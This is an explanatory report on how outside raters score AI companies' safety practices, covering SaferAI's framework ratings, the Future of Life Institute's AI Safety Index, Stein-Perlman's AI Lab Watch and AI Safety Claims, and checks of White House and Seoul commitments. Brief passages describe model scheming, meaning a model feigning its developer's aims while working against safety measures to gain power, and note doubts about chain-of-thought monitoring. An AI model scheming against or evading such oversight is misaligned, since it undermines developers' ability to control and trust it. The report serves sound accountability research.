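| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
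| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

G42, an Emirati company, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. A framework drafted with the raters' help would probably address their criteria, so G42's rank may reflect SaferAI's advice more than how well G42 manages risk.

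Companies did best on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did much worse on giving anyone the independence to object. Only Anthropic has a dedicated executive for AI risk, only G42 has a full management committee for it, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Nine scored zero for seeking out unknown risks, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

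Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly described research they intended to do or properties a safe model should have.

Four companies shared the best score on pause commitments, 50%. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest capability threshold but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. Meta clearly commits to stopping if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not apply if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

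### Changes in frameworks and changes in method

Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. The lower scores are poor evidence that either company had weakened its policies, because SaferAI had changed which documents it counted. In 2024 it gave credit for all public documents, including system cards and research papers, but from 2025 it considered only the frameworks. For example, Anthropic described open-ended tests for unforeseen dangers in a 2022 paper. Stelling and colleagues decided not to count such work unless it appears in the current framework, since the company may have abandoned it.

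SaferAI had good reasons for the narrower scope. A framework is a standing commitment, while a system card describes what a company did for one model. Large companies also publish far more research than small ones, which gave them an advantage under the old rules. But a company with a thin framework and many safety papers would have lost points in 2025 without changing anything.

The method stayed the same between July and December 2025, and the overall scores barely changed. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the two companies' marks because the new versions were vaguer or left more to the company's discretion, though some of xAI's other marks seem to have gone up. xAI's score for risk identification was 5% in the July scoring sheet and 22% in the study. One likely reason is that xAI now publishes a five-step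 account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which no other company had matched.

The score changes are more surprising for companies whose frameworks stayed the same. OpenAI's score for classifying known risks rose from 30% in the July sheet to 63% in the study, while Meta's overall score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%. Anthropic gained 25 points for naming the owners of its risks and lost 25 for its emergency procedures, although both rounds probably assessed the May 2025 version of its policy. If the July sheet records SaferAI's own scores, as the shared criteria suggest, the scorers must have judged the same text differently in the two rounds.

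These revisions largely cancelled out, and OpenAI scored 33% both times. The overall scores are therefore more stable than the component scores. A company that wants to know which part of its framework to improve would learn more from SaferAI's reasoning than from its overall score.

Anthropic's 34% is also for a policy that the company has since replaced. Its 50% for the pause commitment was based on wording that it removed in February 2026, so it would probably score lower on that criterion today. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike the other companies whose changes they examined, explained its reasons at length.

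### The best-of-peers score

Stelling and colleagues also scored an imaginary company that matched the highest mark any of the twelve companies had earned on each of the 65 criteria. With the usual weights, it gets 54%, three times the companies' median of 18% and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

The study's abstract gives 51% instead, because it uses OpenAI's own score of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Combining the best marks from all twelve companies gives 39% in that dimension. Averaging that with 47% for risk identification, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for governance gives 54%, the figure that follows from the method.

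Some of the best marks went to companies near the bottom of the table. Cohere came last overall but did best at ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Naver scored 10% overall but got 90% for its schedule of evaluating a model every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Amazon led on security, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities.

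A company cannot easily claim that nobody in the industry could publish a given commitment when a competitor already has. This argument is strongest in governance, where the imaginary company that combines the best marks gets 75% and the median company gets 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and AI companies could copy those roles. But in risk analysis, even the best marks combine to only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, in which case copying a peer would not help much.

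It is much weaker evidence that a real company could reach 54%. No company has made all these commitments at once, and nobody has shown that they would work together or what they would cost. Amazon can draw on its large cloud business for its security measures, which a startup can't do. Stelling and colleagues raise the possibility that companies with less capable models find bold promises easier to make, since they are less likely to have to act on them soon.

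The calculation also tends to overstate the best practice. When twelve companies are scored by judgement, some marks will be too generous and others too harsh, and taking the highest mark each time tends to select the overly generous ones. The imaginary company's true score is therefore probably somewhat below 54%, though still well above the median.

### A rubric that grades quality

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published another approach before SaferAI released its first ratings. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Assessors grade a framework on each criterion, using six grades from A to F. The researchers suggested three ways outsiders could apply the rubric but did not grade any company's framework themselves.

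One of the rubric's criteria is robustness, so an assessor has to judge whether a framework would hold up. SaferAI instead breaks such broad qualities into specific practices and checks whether the company has committed to them. This makes it easier to say exactly what a company should add, and easier for a reader to dispute a mark. The rubric leaves more to the assessor's opinion, but it also lets an assessor mark down a framework that has every expected part and would still fail.

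Grading each criterion separately avoids having to decide how much robustness counts relative to the others, whereas SaferAI's single percentage depends on such weights. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to do well under the rubric too, but nobody has tested this. They acknowledge that a company can earn a good mark for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A competent assessor of robustness should notice that flaw, so the same framework might do worse under the rubric.

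SaferAI's own scale blurs this distinction. Its descriptions of the higher marks refer to "thorough" or "mature" implementation, but the scorers can see only the company's text, not how it is implemented.

### What a text cannot show

A company that ignores its detailed framework can get a higher score than one with careful internal procedures and a short framework. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had committed to sharing its test results. They say that outsiders cannot tell which companies are careful without independent audits.

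They nonetheless defend scoring the text alone. They chose practices that they think a company should document publicly, so they consider an omission a fault. They recognise that a company may keep its framework vague because precise promises create legal liability, but they argue that a framework is supposed to create that liability so that outsiders can hold the company to what it wrote.

SaferAI tends to favour fixed thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, to which several of the rated companies belong, argued in 2025 that these could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all included wording that took account of what other models could already do or what safeguards competitors used. Stelling and colleagues accept that the competitive problem is real and think companies may need to coordinate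 to solve it. But they worry that if each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the rest to lower theirs.

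## How do the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch grade safety practice?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch grade what companies do as well as what they write, including how they test models before release and how they treat employees who raise concerns. The Index relies on a panel of reviewers. For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, set the weights and scored the companies himself.

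### How the panel reaches a grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence and the reviewers grade it. The staff chose companies for the Summer 2026 edition partly by their standing on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as of 11 April 2026. They also checked which companies were still investing in frontier models and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, is new to this edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten by that April date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

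The 37 indicators fall into six domains of unequal size:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, both by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms (nine) covers models' results on published safety benchmarks, along with watermarking, privacy and real incidents.
- Safety frameworks (four) uses SaferAI's four dimensions, though the reviewers set their own grades.
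- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) ranges from publishing system prompts to lobbying on AI laws.

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition. It added two under current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use.

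On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and two concern financial or other ties between a company and its outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Replies can give the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy, so the evidence on Meta and Google DeepMind came from survey answers and related material such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

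The staff put everything into grading sheets, which reviewers received on 3 June. The sheets also explain Chinese AI law, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones and are subject to more binding rules. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to tell which kind of obligation a company is more likely to honour, and leaves the comparison to the reviewers.

Each reviewer graded every company in the domains that matched their expertise, giving one letter per domain based on a described standard rather than a ranking of the companies. Reviewers chose their own weights, so one could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on its treatment of dissenting staff. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain averages.

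Each domain counts for a sixth of a company's overall score, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The table gives the grades from July 2026, with the overall scores from December 2025 for comparison.

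| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Score | December 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
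| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 | – |

Of the 54 domain grades, ten are better than a C and 18 are an F.

Averaging the published letter grades does not give the published overall scores. The institute uses the American scale, on which a B+ is worth 3.3 points, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's six grades average 2.55 on this scale, but its overall score is 2.66.

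The most likely explanation is that the institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters. It describes the numbers as grade boundaries, so a B- would mean anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and the overall score would come from the exact domain averages. The overall grades fit this, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-. All nine companies also score 0.06 to 0.31 points higher than their letters would give, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would probably have produced errors in both directions.

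Rounding down also hides differences within a grade. The institute names OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a C+. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the boundary for a C+. The institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in one passage of the accompanying text.

### What the reviewers rewarded and faulted

Existential safety was the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. Those companies scored above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. Without this domain, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9, a B-.

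Part of the low grade comes from the reviewers' technical opinions. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Reviewers were also sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Many safety researchers work on these techniques and think them worthwhile, and a panel of those researchers would probably have graded more generously.

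In risk assessment, the reviewers found three gaps at nearly every company. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI helps people cause harm, on its flagship model. Almost none had let a genuinely independent party review its safety evaluations. Companies also said little about the risks of using a model internally before its release. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers counted this delay as a weakness, though other companies may have had the same delay and not mentioned it.

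The grades for current harms combine benchmark results with a company's real-world record, and the two can conflict. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, for strong benchmark results and firm limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The reviewers graded the company without full information about the strike, which the company also lacked.

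Reviewers also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and others had contributed to users' suicides. xAI failed the domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. None of these companies has published a framework, but the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The reviewers were more critical of the four leading companies than these grades suggest, because all four had weakened their pause commitments. Axios used that finding as its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

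The standard depends on who the reviewers are. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, and advises all three to do more of their own safety research and not simply follow the government's rules. A reviewer who trusted binding law more than voluntary promises might have counted compliance in a company's favour.

Reviewers sometimes drew different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Some found too little to evaluate governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising it publicly.

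### Four editions

The index covered six companies in its first edition at the end of 2024, eight by December 2025 and nine in July 2026.

Kulp (2025) noted in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few of the grades in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index were above a C. Seven of the eight companies in that edition scored lower in July 2026, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Most of the decline came from companies outside the top three. xAI lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lost less than 0.1. Meta was the only company to improve, rising from sixth to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework.

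Letter grades can make a change in score look larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, while Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 and kept its D-. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, OpenAI's loss would equal about four of their 42 grades dropping one step, such as from a B to a B-. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, Robert Trager of Oxford University, and the two new indicators gave reviewers more incidents to consider. A change of a few hundredths may therefore not reflect any change in a company's conduct.

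The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way. The reviewers gave specific reasons for xAI's fall, such as the Grok images and the lack of any test data on AI research abilities. xAI also did not answer the survey this time, so the reviewers had less evidence from the company. The index does not show how much each cause contributed to xAI's fall.

### The index's limits and the institute's position

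The institute lists several limits of its method. Its staff cannot verify what companies claim and must assume official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they publish, the staff find it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. They left out some important subjects for lack of evidence, including how much companies spend to protect model weights from theft. One reviewer thought the benchmarks gave an unrepresentative picture of current harm, and the institute agrees that the benchmarks probably understate it. It also accepts that giving reviewers freedom makes their grades less consistent with one another.

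The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can score lower for disagreeing with the institute's policy position.

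That indicator has only a small effect on the overall score, about 0.07 points if a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally. The choice of domains matters more, since existential safety makes up a sixth of the score.

Some reviewers are also advocates. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal founded an organisation called Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The Future of Life Institute says that it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest. Strong public views probably affect how a reviewer judges a company that opposes regulation, even though they are not a financial conflict. Critics can at least inspect the evidence, because the institute publishes the grading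 sheets and the companies' survey answers.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 with his post *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He grouped his list of actions into categories and looked for public evidence that each company was taking them. He weighted each category, and each criterion within it, by its importance for safety and by how much the available evidence could show about it.

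Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, criticised the first version in detail. He thought the criteria focused too much on the danger of AI systems escaping human control, and that the site should state this focus openly. He objected that it gave many points for voluntary promises, which companies can break. He also thought the security scores seemed backwards, since they favoured startups over large technology companies with much longer experience of protecting valuable data. Stein-Perlman disputed some of the facts but called the feedback very helpful. He replied to a similar complaint about Google's security that he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it.

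The rebuilt scorecard of May 2025 covered seven companies. The table gives the scores and weights from the 13 July version of AI Lab Watch (2025).

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
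| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

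Scheming here means a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against the developer's safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman thought a company should prepare to catch such a model, especially when the company's own staff use it before release. No company scored above 8%.

The security category is just as demanding. By the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company should be ready to protect its model weights and code even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five zero. These scores mean that Stein-Perlman found almost no public evidence of preparation for the hardest case, not that anyone could steal the weights.

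Anthropic earned fewer than three of its 27 points in the three categories about preventing scheming, misuse and theft, which make up 45% of the total weight. About 21 came from risk assessment and safety research. A company could therefore rank first by publishing a lot of research and testing its models carefully, while doing little of what Stein-Perlman considered necessary to contain a dangerous model.

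### A scorecard whose author doubted the scores

Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. On the site itself, he wrote that he stood by the words more than the numbers, and that the weights and many of the scores were largely judgement calls.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers conveyed real information, and that he knew of no design that would make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

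Another reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called it silly to score companies by guesswork and asked what 100%, or 37%, was supposed to mean. A score of 100% is fairly clear, because it means that a company does everything on Stein-Perlman's list. But he did not consider the list exhaustive, so even that company might not be safe. Middle scores such as 37% are harder to interpret, because a company can reach them in many different ways.

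The ranking is less arbitrary than the percentages. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and no other company would score above 5%. The order at the top would stay the same. This tests only the category weights, not whether Stein-Perlman chose the right criteria or scored them fairly.

### AI Safety Claims

Stein-Perlman's scorecard recorded whether a company tested its models. While rebuilding it, he started a second site, AI Safety Claims, to assess whether the published results of companies' dangerous capability evaluations supported their conclusions that their models were safe. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he called this nearly the only analysis of its kind that he knew of.

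The main example in Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) was the risk that OpenAI's o3 model could help people make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said several of its evaluations showed its models were on the cusp of this ability, meaning they had not reached it.

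OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish stronger models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts. OpenAI did not explain how these results led it to conclude that o3 had not crossed the threshold, or what results would have led it to conclude the opposite. Stein-Perlman argued that the scores seemed to point towards dangerous abilities and certainly did not rule them out.

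OpenAI could have had a good reason, since its four tests measure what a model knows, and making a weapon also takes practical skill that a novice may not get from correct answers. One commenter made the related argument that current tests require neither long-term memory nor continuous learning, so a high score is weak evidence of real-world usefulness. Stein-Perlman's complaint still stands, because OpenAI had not published such an argument and outsiders could not check it. He recorded no reply from OpenAI.

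Stein-Perlman raised a different problem about Anthropic, concerning elicitation, which means getting better results from a model by giving it suitable tools, more attempts or a better setup. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for its predecessor. METR had earlier got 51% from that same predecessor, a gap ten times as large as the one between the two models. Anthropic said in its report that differences in its internal infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have discussed METR's result and explained how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation, though he conceded that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

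Meta tested its models' hacking abilities, found low scores, and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence at that stage. When other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model was not dangerous but argued that Meta's tests could not have shown this. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

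By late August 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They relied on safeguards to keep those models safe, mainly output filters and security against theft. This change fits Stein-Perlman's view that earlier models were already close to having such abilities, but it does not show that he was right about o3, because the companies were describing their most powerful models at that time.

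On safeguards, he thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were robust, but not a complete case for safety. DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. xAI claimed it could stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its models' critical information, which he found very implausible. He condensed these judgements into a small scorecard on AI Safety Claims, where he tracked how companies handled misuse, security and misaligned models.

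xAI was also the subject of a separate critique of its new safety framework. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a listing of his newsletter, includes his note that xAI had not replied a week after he first published it.

### Why the two sites stopped

Stein-Perlman last updated AI Safety Claims on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September. His newsletter ended around the same time, with an issue on the companies' lobbying.

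His earlier remarks suggest some reasons. At the 2024 launch he said he had originally wanted the project to attract attention but had realised weeks earlier that it would not. He expected someone backed by a credible organisation to do that job soon, and he was looking for an institution to take over his site. He also said he would decide, based on feedback, whether to keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it. By September 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published two editions of an index with well-known reviewers, and newspapers were covering it.

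In a comment on his June 2025 post, he also wrote that he did not expect the results of the evaluations he was studying to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models. He still thought that good evaluations were better than none. He made both remarks before he stopped, so they may not fully explain why he did.

The institute's staff used his record of companies' safety research for the 2026 index and had to add everything the companies had published since his last update.

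## Have developers kept the voluntary commitments they signed?

Most companies have kept some of the promises they signed, but few have published enough to show that they kept all of them. Pledge checks judge companies against a text they signed, so a company can't object that it never agreed to the standard, as it can when it does badly in an index. But governments worded these texts loosely, so the checkers must first decide what each promise requires.

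### Turning a pledge into a checklist

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

They split the eight commitments into 30 duties, each quoted from the original text. For example, the commitment on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, became three duties. The company must test its own models, bring in outside testers, and cover every kind of risk on the White House's list.

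The researchers accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately marked each duty as met or unmet, giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The seventh commitment includes "protecting children", which the White House did not define. It could mean stopping a model from producing sexual images of children, or watching how young children use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues gave the point for any constructive step. Anthropic earned it by reporting abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Meta earned it by working with the centre and with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. A scorer who counted the encryption against Meta would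 have withheld the point.

The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 marks, or 24%. Wang and colleagues say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a main cause. In the 2025 transparency index, where the researchers wrote their own questions, scorers disagreed on about 11%.

### Scores against the White House and British lists

On average, the 16 companies met 53.3% of the 30 duties in the White House commitments. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83.3%. Both figures match the individual marks, except that the paper gives two scores for Palantir. One is 37% overall, with no marks for protecting its model weights, and the other is 47%, with full marks for it. The published average is consistent only with the higher score. The same discrepancy explains why the paper gives the average for weight security as both 17% and 23%. Weight security was the weakest of the eight commitments on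 either figure.

A score of zero on weight security is poor evidence that a company's security is bad. The signatories promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how they do it, and a detailed description could help someone steal them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything.

Other marks were too generous. Eight of the companies make no models that generate images or sound, yet each got full marks for watermarking such content. Without those points, companies met about 50% of the commitments that applied to them.

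The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Forum membership earned companies up to two points for sharing information, which accounts for about seven percentage points of the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed first scored higher, but this is largely the same result, because six of the seven July 2023 signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

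An earlier rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, hosted by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared six companies' safety policies with British government guidance. The government published the guidance, which recommended 42 practices for frontier developers, on 27 October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. The companies released their policies the same day at the government's request. They had not signed up to the recommended practices, so a low score did not mean they had broken a commitment.

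Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people scored or checked each mark. A policy got two points if it met a practice, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it failed. One point could mean partial compliance or doubt on the scorer's part. A company marked "maybe" on all 42 practices would have scored 50%, two percentage points more than Meta.

| Company | Signed White House commitments | White House duties met, end of 2024 | Score on British practices, October 2023 |
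|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 74% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 82% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 75% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 75% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 58% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 48% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | – |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | – |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | – |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | – |
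| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | – |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | – |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | – |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | – |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | – |

Some of the British marks reflect how a company read the question. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, because it seems to have thought the government meant only user data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had written it too broadly. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

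### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments set a date for signatories to publish a safety framework, which makes that commitment easier to check than most. The Midas Project put the deadline at 10 February 2025 and graded the 16 original signatories on how well they had met the commitment. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

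Counting documents gives a more favourable result. METR's list from early 2025 includes frameworks from ten of the 16 companies, though xAI's was only a draft. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so even the number of companies that published nothing depends on what counts as a framework. The six Fs probably went to these six companies. If so, four companies, including Meta and xAI, published something the Midas Project considered incomplete.

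Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project and built the tracker, explained on LessWrong why he doubted some frameworks. Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether a policy with such conditions fulfils a commitment. Competition is a real difficulty, as Stelling and colleagues accept, but the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, so his stricter reading seems closer to what the companies signed. He also told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take".

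The companies' own accounts are more favourable. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published three days before the deadline, cites the Preparedness Framework the company issued in December 2023. But the Midas Project found risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI.

Little changed during 2025. NVIDIA, a later signatory, published a framework, but by December METR still counted none from the same six original signatories or from two later ones, 01.AI and Minimax.

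### xAI's missed date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a document that was not finished. The draft of February 2025 was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, and Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version.

xAI missed its own deadline for a promised AI safety report, as the Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The company gave no official explanation, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, AIChief's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. In July, xAI released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

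xAI (2025) dated its final framework 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and just over three months after its own. xAI (2025) issued another version in December, which it said complied with California's new law, and the one that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 is the latest. So xAI has now fulfilled the duty to publish, though it did so late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card

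Google's case concerns the report that should accompany a model. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, starts its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* on 25 March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free without publishing anything about its safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

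On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken its promises to the White House and at an international summit. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) a week later, 22 days after releasing the model, and promised in it to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

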